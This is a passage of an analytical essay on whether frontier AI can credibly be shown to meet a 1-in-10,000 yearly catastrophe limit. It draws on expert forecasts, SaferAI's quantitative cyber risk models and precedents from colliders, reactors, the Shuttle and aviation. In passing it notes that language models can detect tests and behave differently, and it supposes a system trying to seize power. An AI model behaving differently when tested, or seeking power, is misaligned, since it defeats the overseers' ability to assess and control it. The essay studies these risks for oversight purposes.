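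Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. One reason they give is that a forecaster who is unsure about a probability has an incentive to report the higher end of her range, because a common scoring rule penalizes her heavily if she gives almost no chance to something that then happens. They explain in a footnote that she in fact scores best, on expectation, by reporting the average of her range. The average is the right number for judging compliance with a limit because it includes her uncertainty, just as an assessor's estimate has to include the chance that a safety case is flawed.

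They aim their argument at people who want to restrict AI because the risk is high, and say that those people have the burden of proof. A numerical limit moves that burden to the developer, who has to show that the risk is low. If there are no similar events, no theory and no forecaster with a relevant record, the developer can't use expert judgement to support a figure below 1 in 10,000 either.

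### Grounds for doubt

An assessor can conclude that the tournament doesn't show the limit is met without deciding which group is right. If she takes a weighted average of only the two groups' medians for the world as a whole, it stays below 1 in 10,000 per year only if the experts' figure gets less than about 15% of the weight. If she instead averages the superforecasters' figure with Hubinger's 1% per year, his must get less than about 1 in 200 of the weight. She would need strong evidence to give informed people's estimates so little weight, and neither group's record provides it.

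Doubt about the world's total risk doesn't automatically apply to a particular system. A program that can only output chess moves meets the limit even if Hubinger is right about the next decade. To find grounds for doubting that a specific frontier model meets it, a regulator would have to ask experts about that model, with its actual safeguards and planned uses. Their reasons might be more useful than their probabilities. An expert who describes a route to catastrophe that the developer never considered has found a gap in the safety case, even if her estimate of its likelihood is unreliable.

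Experts can show more skill on questions that resolve within months, such as how long attackers will need to get past a new filter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts, on AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. An organiser could use these short-term questions to weight experts by Cooke's method, then ask them about the separate steps that might lead to a catastrophe. Someone would still have to combine their estimates into a total risk, which is what a quantitative risk model does.

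## How precise are the quantitative risk models now being built for AI?

A quantitative risk model estimates both the total risk and the uncertainty in that total. In December 2025, a group led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published three papers on building such models for AI. One of them, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The paper estimates that if the criminals who attack small firms this way had full use of the best AI of late 2025, the average damage would be between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year.

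The upper figure is about 200 times the lower one. Cybercrime happens every day and leaves records, so it should be one of the easier AI risks to estimate.

### From a test score to a sum of money

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method in six steps, beginning with the choice of scenarios. In cybersecurity, each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The paper's suggested lists allow 560 combinations, so modellers keep only a few that are realistic, were common in the past, and are likely to change with AI.

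The modellers then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance of success depends on a series of smaller steps, such as getting into a network and moving from one computer to another. For each factor, they estimate a baseline, its value when attackers get no useful help from AI.

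To add AI's effect to the model, the modelers choose benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could do every task up to a certain difficulty. For example, they might show experts a coding task and ask how likely it is that a criminal gang could write a particular kind of malware using a system that could do that task but no harder coding task. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

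Finally, the modellers connect everything in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which. The AI system's benchmark score affects the factors, which determine the damage. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the one before it did. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

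Because every estimate is a range, the result is a range too. In a method called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a total. It repeats this many times (100,000 in the cyber study). The spread of the totals shows the uncertainty about the average yearly damage, so the damage in any single year could fall outside it.

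### Ransomware against small firms

In the scenario with the most detailed workings, gangs of about ten professionals attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in a public web application, steal data, encrypt the firm's files, and demand a ransom.

Nobody has a list of these gangs, so Murray and colleagues estimate their number. They start with 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assume that about 200 are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those go after firms of this size, which leaves 80. About 40% of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those 32 get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

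The modelers estimate in three ways how many attacks each gang attempts in a year. They get 150 from the gang's working hours, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep the gang together. They settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

An attempt has to get through nine uncertain steps, each with a chance of success between 50% and 90%, and the chance of getting through all nine is 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The total is about $0.8 million per successful attack, so the baseline damage is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

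The researchers check this against records. Their figures imply that ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the trade earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransom payments recorded worldwide in 2024. This check can reveal a badly wrong total, but it can't confirm the individual factors, because an overestimate of one may offset an underestimate of another. For instance, the figure of 350 attempts comes from dividing recorded successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. Using the model's own rate of 6.4% would raise it to about 550, above the top of the range.

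The next table shows how uncertain the factors are once the gangs have AI. "Late-2025 AI" means a system that can do 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated values.

| Factor | Baseline, most likely value | Range with late-2025 AI | Top of range divided by bottom |
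|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 4 to 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 71 to 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 0.44% to 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $280,000 to $1.8 million | 7 |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | 199 |

The two middle columns can't be compared to find the effect of AI, because the $102 million was calculated by multiplying most likely values, not by simulation. When Murray and colleagues compare simulated averages, late-2025 AI increases the damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical system that could do every benchmark task increases it further.

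### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose we calculate a risk by multiplying five estimates, and we are 90% sure that each is within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors are independent, they tend to partly cancel. If they also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where tripling and dividing by three count as equal errors, we can be 90% sure that the product is within a factor of about 12 (3^√5) of the true risk. But if all five estimates are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 243 (3^5).

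The same rule works well for the ransomware model. Combining the widths of the four factors in the table as if their errors were independent gives a total width of about 200, almost exactly the width from the simulation. If the four errors always went in the same direction, the total width would be about 29,000.

The real uncertainty is probably somewhere between these two figures. An expert who overrates AI's hacking ability is likely to overrate it at several steps. The simulation takes all the values in each draw from one expert, which allows for some experts being generally more worried than others. But it draws each factor separately from that expert's ranges, so it doesn't allow for the expert being wrong about all of them for the same reason.

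Across all nine scenarios, the researchers found that the four factors contribute similar amounts to the uncertainty, so measuring any one of them exactly would not remove most of it. In the ransomware model, the chance of success has the widest range. Even if the researchers knew it exactly, the top of the range for total damage would still be about 52 times the bottom.

With a range this wide, a central estimate below 1 in 10,000 doesn't show that the risk is below that threshold. For example, a model of extinction risk might have a central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per year and the same relative uncertainty as the ransomware model, a factor of about 14 either way. On the bell-curve assumption, the average of the possible values would be 3.6 times the central estimate, or about 1 in 5,500, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. That average is above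 the limit, even though the central estimate is half the limit. For 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, the central estimate would have to be about 1 in 140,000 or lower.

A wide range is therefore not a problem if the central estimate is low enough. If the central estimate were 1 in 10 million, the risk would still be below 1 in 10,000 even if that estimate were several hundred times too low. But the chance that the model had left something out would then matter much more than the uncertainty in the factors it included, as it does for a safety case.

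In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say their approach can support claims with high confidence despite these uncertainties. It can for some claims. An assessor could use the ransomware figures to say with 95% confidence that yearly damage exceeds $8.8 million. But a developer who has to show that a risk is low needs the upper end of the range, where the ransomware model is least informative.

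### Nine experts and a language model

The ranges in the table came from a language model. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario and revise them after a discussion. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so for the other eight the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different invented experts. They also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with those of the human experts.

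The language model's estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These differences also multiply, so the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total damage were much higher than the language model's, in some cases over ten times as high.

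The language model's estimates were also less uncertain than the human ones, especially for more capable AI, so the 200-fold range for ransomware is probably too narrow to reflect what experts believe. The human estimates were also more lopsided. Their average for total damage was higher than three-quarters of the simulated values, which means a minority of very high values largely determined it.

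Some of the human experts gave odd answers. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed most with the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation between disagreement and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. This check only compares the experts with each other, and nobody has records that would show whether they were right.

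In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, late-2025 AI seemed to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers think part of the reduction came from its tendency to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40, with 10 most likely. The curve the researchers use for quantities then has an average of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6, or 13.5. If the language model's range is 5 to 15, also with 10 most likely, the average is 10. The simulation would then show 26% fewer gangs, although the most likely number hadn't changed.

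The team tested its expert review directly only once, by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert had to check. He objected to all three. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign in the methodology paper that the process works, at least for cybersecurity. The result is encouraging, but three detections out of three give 95% confidence only that he would catch more than about 37% of such errors.

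Linking the factors to benchmarks adds another source of error. The researchers use Cybench to predict how AI would change ransom payments, although they doubt that ransom size has much to do with either of their two benchmarks. They also had no benchmark for social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attack. Yet late-2025 AI increased the damage most in the phishing scenario, where criminals do this with fake messages.

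### One factor, after an experiment

Experiments could replace some of these guesses. A randomised trial can give AI to some participants and not others to measure uplift, which is how much AI improves people's success at a task. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported such a trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. They estimated an uplift of 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is consistent with anything from a drop of about a quarter in the novices' success to more than a doubling.

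That interval extends a factor of about 1.9 either side of its midpoint. This is more precise than the factor of three in the earlier example, but the product of five estimates this precise would still be uncertain by a factor of about four either way. If the estimate stayed at 1.4 and the interval narrowed with the square root of the number of participants, as sampling error usually does, a trial would need about 540 novices to rule out the possibility of no effect.

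The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much the stronger models of late 2026 would help. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues had given this kind of limit as a reason to rely on benchmarks. Uplift studies are expensive and apply only to the models tested. Benchmarks are easy to repeat on each new model, but someone then has to guess from the scores how much the model would help people doing real work, which is what the trial measured.

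Uplift is also only one factor in a model of biological attacks. Murray and colleagues cite 2025 work by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti that starts from imagined results of uplift studies. One example supposes that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become. That estimate also depends on how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and how far the virus would spread, none of which a trial with volunteers can measure.

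### A model of extinction

None of the nine cyber scenarios involves extinction or loss of control over an AI system, and the researchers measure all the damage in dollars. They designed their general method to cover loss of control too, but it estimates how much AI adds to a baseline risk. The researchers acknowledge in their methodology paper that loss of control has no baseline of the usual kind. The risk without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero, so the experts would have to estimate the whole risk without a baseline.

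Murray and colleagues had the same problem with cyberattacks that don't happen yet, such as amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium-processing plant. The baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and choosing realistic values for a world with AI is a different task from adjusting known ones. They add that threats nobody has thought of would need another approach.

A modeller could use the previous AI system as the baseline, which might show whether the new system is more dangerous. But to turn that comparison into a yearly probability, the modeller would need to know the old system's risk, which nobody knows either.

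Extinction through an engineered pandemic does have a baseline rate, but the historical record is too short to estimate it well. Genetic engineering is about fifty years old, and fifty years without such an extinction give 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 6%, which is 600 times the threshold. The true rate is presumably much lower, but a modeller would have to use judgement to estimate how much lower.

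Suppose someone built a five-factor model of loss of control anyway, and its central estimate was 1 in 100,000 per year. If each factor were accurate to within a factor of three, the range would run from about 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 8,600, so its upper end would still exceed the limit of 1 in 10,000. That accuracy would be hard to achieve. The ransomware model's chance of success is uncertain by a factor of nearly six either way, even with criminal records available. If one of the five factors were the chance that the system would try to seize power given the opportunity, and experts knew this only to within a factor of 1,000, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 1,400 either way. Measuring the other four more accurately would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

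Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) take a broader approach by adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Engineers use this method to trace how an accident could happen, either by working back from the accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it (a fault tree) or by working forward from one failure through its possible consequences (an event tree). According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues look for hazards by examining what a system can do, what it knows, and what it has access to. They then multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

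Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood, rather than give an exact probability, and to assign it a level of severity, which can be as high as "globally catastrophic". The bands avoid a false impression of precision, but they can be too broad to show whether a system meets a limit. If three chances were each between 1% and 10%, their product could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, a range that includes the 1 in 10,000 threshold. Murray and colleagues also warn that the method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

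### What the models are useful for

The cyber study is meant to help companies see which attacks to guard against first and evaluators see where a new test would reduce uncertainty most. It is also meant to help AI developers make better decisions about release, and regulators could eventually use such work to set limits on expected harm. For now, the study calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but says the results can still help people compare risks.

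The total matters least when the model is used to compare safeguards within one scenario. Suppose better-separated networks halved the chance that a ransomware gang could move from one computer to another. Because the model multiplies its factors, yearly damage would also halve, whether it had been $9 million or $1.7 billion. This assumes the gangs wouldn't respond by making more attempts or choosing another route. The study also leaves out the attackers' chance of getting past an AI system's own safeguards, because the researchers judged that determined attackers usually could. A developer would have to add that factor to compare its filters with other measures.

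The cancellation doesn't help in deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price, because that depends on the total damage. Spending $20 million a year to halve the damage makes sense if the damage is $100 million a year, but not if it is $9 million.

Ranking different risks is harder than comparing safeguards. If two scenarios are each as uncertain as the ransomware one and their errors are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about 42 either way. A modeller could be confident about which was worse only if the estimates were very far apart. Shared errors would distort the ranking less, since it would still be right if the same experts exaggerated both risks equally.

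Finding gaps doesn't require accurate numbers. Evaluators could create the missing benchmark for social engineering now, even if every dollar figure in the study is wrong. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that laying out the steps to a harm is valuable even before anyone puts numbers on them. Doing so also lets experts find the exact step they disagree about, which is difficult when each offers only an overall probability of catastrophe.

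Deciding whether a system meets a fixed limit requires an absolute estimate of its risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. But they don't think probabilities will be enough. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines each combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against particular unacceptable events. They conclude that AI needs such guarantees too. Present AI systems are too opaque to provide these guarantees, so the paper calls for research into provably safe designs.

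## Has any field credibly shown a catastrophe probability this low?

Other fields have claimed very low probabilities of catastrophe, and some of the claims are old enough to compare with what happened later. Physicists argued that particle colliders had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. A 1975 study put the chance of a nuclear reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year. NASA managers estimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and aircraft designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight-hours. Only the physicists had to consider human extinction, so people could count the accidents that happened in the other three fields.

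### The Moon as a test record

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei in a new machine. Some people feared it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had converted the whole planet. After questions in the media, the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

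In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues thought the theoretical case against a disaster was already compelling, but they also looked for natural collisions similar to RHIC's. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been hitting iron in the Moon's surface for about five billion years. About 10²⁸ pairs of iron nuclei have collided there at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying the Moon. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

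A strangelet made on the Moon would usually be moving fast, and would break up before it came to rest. To allow for this, the reviewers counted only one lunar collision in a million, which left 10²² useful trials. If the chance of a dangerous strangelet were much above 1 in 10²² per collision, the Moon would probably have gone. The machine's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would therefore carry a total risk of at most about 1 in 50 billion. The bound changes enormously with the kind of collision that counts as similar:

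| Lunar collisions counted | Bound on the risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older machine's energy | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold or similar on iron, at the older machine's energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at the new machine's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold or similar on iron, at the new machine's energy | No useful bound |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory suggested that strangelets form more easily at lower energies. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, used the observed number of exploding stars to derive a bound of 1 in 50 million over ten years. A strangelet made in space could drift into a newly forming star and eventually make it explode, so the number of explosions limits how often this happens. The bound fails if a strangelet lasts long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decays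 before it can reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues considered such assumptions contrived, but admitted that anyone willing to make them would find "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

### How reassuring is a bound?

The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 over ten years as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected, and the reviewers withdrew the claim. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) says no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure for the destruction of the Earth. The AI threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year allows about ten times as much risk over the same period.

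Kent stresses that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The true risk may well be zero, and a bound is only the largest risk the evidence doesn't rule out. But anyone who relies on the bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. For a population of six billion, Dar and colleagues' bound allows an expected 120 deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British rules on radioactive waste aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that kills about five people below one in a million. Scaling that limit to an accident that kills everyone on Earth gives about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, 100 billion times stricter than the AI threshold.

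The lunar bounds are also weaker than they look. If the risk were exactly at the stated bound, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size. For 95% confidence, each bound must be about three times higher, which turns the bound of 1 in 100,000 over ten years into about 1 in 330,000 per year. That is far too high by Kent's standard, but it is 33 times below the AI threshold, provided that iron collisions are a fair substitute for gold ones.

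### White dwarfs and neutron stars

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, faced a similar question about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and those hitting the Sun about a billion.

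The main worry this time was microscopic black holes. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything it creates flies off at enormous speed. The LHC's beams collide head-on, so some of what they create could move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A fast black hole with an electric charge would still stop inside the Earth, but one without a charge could pass through, and in that case the Earth's survival would not be evidence that slow ones are harmless.

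*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) closed this gap using white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, uncharged black holes. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short distances. If this effect extends less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to do noticeable harm before the Sun dies. If it extends more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see, some of them over a billion years old. Because these ranges overlap, any black holes that could threaten the Earth would already have destroyed those white dwarfs.

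Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure, they assumed the worst, for example that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. Accepted physics predicts that black holes this small evaporate almost instantly, and that anything that prevented this would also prevent them from losing their charge. Giddings and Mangano's argument is needed only if both predictions are wrong.

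Evidence from the stars is also less vulnerable to survivorship bias, which Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found in arguments based on the Earth's survival. Ord and colleagues observe that Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected its safety argument for this bias. Tegmark and Bostrom made the correction by using the date of the Earth's formation to estimate that natural catastrophes occur at a rate of at most one per billion years. Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the date is no evidence about the risk, because a planet that forms late is as likely to survive its next billion years as one that formed early. The white dwarf argument largely avoids this dispute, since people would still be here to notice if distant stars had been destroyed.

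The process behind these reviews was less impressive than the physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the reasons for confidence kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 report relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate. After a prominent physicist questioned that theory in 2004, CERN commissioned the work on stars. Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 safety group gave its theory division as their address, and one of them later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". Four ordinary engineering reviews also failed to catch a design flaw that made an LHC magnet unit explode during a test in 2007.

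Even so, the collider argument is strong enough to allow for considerable doubt. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the whole case is flawed. By the formula for flawed arguments, the risk would exceed 1 in 10,000 per year only if a flaw meant a yearly risk of more than about 1%. That is hard to believe when nobody has a reason to expect dangerous black holes. Ord and colleagues wanted more analysis before the LHC started, but their example used a stricter limit of 1,000 expected deaths, or a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million. By the standard proposed for AI, physicists did credibly show that the risk was low enough.

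### Counting meltdowns

Nuclear engineers had no natural record to use, so they built a model. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), used event trees and fault trees to trace how a chain of failures could melt a reactor's core. It estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which is only a factor of two below the AI threshold.

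The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the general method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. According to the NRC's policy statement of January 1979, they did conclude that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". Lewis said the same in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

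The NRC accepted these findings. *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Chilk, 1979) relays an instruction to send the review to everyone known to have the study, and never again to distribute the study without it. The campaign group WISE International quotes the NRC as saying it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

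Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average estimate of the danger was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. But it agrees with Lewis that the study understated the uncertainty, and estimates that the error bars were 13 times too narrow.

Later accidents provide a rough check. By the time of the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, we would expect 0.7 core melts in that time. The number that actually happened depends on what counts:

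| What counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 6 |
| The same, with Chernobyl | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 27 |
| Every reactor that melted in the three accidents | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 1,100 |

A defender of the study can leave out Chernobyl, because the study covered American plants and the Soviet reactor had a very different design. A critic can reply that Fukushima should count three times, since three cores melted. The last column treats those meltdowns as independent, but one tsunami caused all three. Counting them separately therefore exaggerates the evidence against the study, while counting them as one accident hides that a single cause can damage several reactors at once.

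The 1975 estimate holds up on the first count and looks too low on the second, though not conclusively. The suggestion that it was 12 times too high holds up less well, because at 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year the chance of even two accidents would have been only about 1 in 570. After 36 years and several meltdowns, we still don't know whether the 1975 estimate, which is close to the AI threshold, was right.

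### One in 100,000, or one in a hundred

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts that NASA's management told the official inquiry it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

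If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose one. The flight record could not have supported that figure, because *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight, and 24 flights without a loss give 95% confidence only that the risk per flight is below about 12%.

The shuttles flew 135 times in all, and NASA lost a second one, *Columbia*, in 2003. The chance of losing two or more was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'. Feynman collected the engineers' figures after the first accident, so hindsight may have raised them. The 110 flights after that accident are a fairer test, and one of them ended in a loss.

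Six months before the accident, engineers at the booster rockets' manufacturer warned that the rubber seals could fail and cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but NASA officials challenged them and their own managers overruled them.

People can easily start treating a target as an estimate if nobody asks for the calculation behind it. Kent describes an older example from the atomic bomb project, when physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the risk had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicists' analysis gave good reasons why ignition wouldn't happen, but it contained no such probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested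 that Compton had made the number up.

### A billion flight-hours

Rushby explains the arithmetic behind aviation's target of one in a billion per flight hour. An airline fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours in total. If the design could fail catastrophically in 100 ways and none should happen in the fleet's lifetime, each must happen less than once in a billion hours.

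The target therefore applies to each type of failure, and no fleet can confirm it. Ten million hours without a particular failure give 95% confidence only that its rate is below about one per 3.3 million hours, which is 300 times the target. Confirming the target at the same confidence would take three billion hours without that failure, or 60 years of all the world's flying at the 50 million flight-hours a year that Bishop used.

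Aviation's record does show a low overall accident rate. Price's rough estimate assumes 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident in 12 million flights. At that rate, an airliner that makes 1,500 flights a year has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of a serious accident each year, which is slightly worse than 1 in 10,000.

Bishop's account of aircraft software suggests that airlines could learn this rate only by carrying passengers for many millions of hours. That experience is useful only while new aircraft resemble old ones. The Boeing 737 had been in service for about fifty years when Boeing introduced a new version, the MAX, with added software that could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

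### Does frontier AI have anything similar?

Frontier AI has neither the natural record of billions of years that colliders had nor the operational record of billions of flight-hours that airliners have. Language models came into wide use only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Four years without an extinction give 95% confidence only that the yearly risk has been below about 50%. As with parallel testing, the huge number of queries in that time doesn't lengthen the record.

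The collider argument also relied on stable physics. Iron nuclei behave the same way on the Moon as in a laboratory, but a language model can sometimes detect a test and could then behave differently. Attackers also change their methods once they learn what works. Even with stable physics, a more powerful collider needs a new argument. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated the safety analysis for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's design energy, which was possible because the same equations apply at both energies. AI developers have no equations that predict a larger model's behaviour from a smaller one's.

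Aircraft makers usually change a proven design in small steps, under strict rules for developing software. The steps between AI models can be much larger. For example, AISI's hardened network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, so a record of safe use for the earlier model would have been poor evidence of the later one's safety.

A developer might cite human history as a longer record. If an AI system could do no more than one skilled person with the same access, then the billions of people who have lived without causing human extinction are evidence that the system is safe. But a person can't make a million copies of herself overnight, and this difference could matter as much as the difference between fast and slow black holes. Most of history also doesn't count, because for nearly all of it no one had the technology to cause extinction.

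The collider argument applies most closely to a model that is weaker in every relevant way than one already in free use. If for three years anyone has been able to download the stronger model, remove its safeguards and connect it to any tool, the world has already been exposed to something more dangerous than the new model, just as the Earth has been exposed to cosmic rays more energetic than the LHC's beams. This could be a good argument for release if the limit covers only the risk that a system adds, as long as the new model isn't so much cheaper that far more people use it.

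A three-year record is too short to establish the total risk, so the developer would also need a strong argument that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, such as one could make for a very weak model or a program that only plays chess. But if a model is more capable than all its predecessors, the developer can't compare it with a stronger one, because no stronger model has been in use.

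## If nobody can show that the limit is met, should the system be deployed?

A developer's failure to show that its system meets the limit doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. Suppose one new model has a true yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10 million and another has a risk of 1 in 1,000. If no available evidence can establish a risk below 1 in 10,000, neither model can be shown to meet the limit. A rule that blocks every unproven system would keep the first model out of use, while a rule that allows every system not proven dangerous might release the second. Choosing between these rules requires deciding which mistake is worse.

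Littlewood and Strigini described the choices for critical software that nobody could validate. Its owners could keep it out of use, or they could use it and admit to having only limited confidence in its safety. Alternatively, society could set a weaker requirement, perhaps only for the system's early life, and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk. They objected to what they saw as the practice in aviation, which was to demand an extremely low failure rate, accept that nobody could prove it, and certify the software by some other, insufficient method. (Some people called this a caricature.)

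A weaker limit may still be impossible to verify. To have 95% confidence that a system meets a limit of 1 in 100 per year, a developer would need to run it for 300 years without a failure. Starting with a weaker limit and tightening it later also makes more sense for software that might crash an aircraft than for AI that might cause extinction, because nobody would be left after an extinction to tighten the limit.

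### Who should bear the doubt?

Stuart Russell thinks developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe before releasing it. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he points out that regulators already require this in nuclear power, aviation and medicine. The developer knows the most about its system and profits from releasing it, while everyone else shares the danger. Russell also expects the requirement to push developers to do more research on making AI predictable and controllable.

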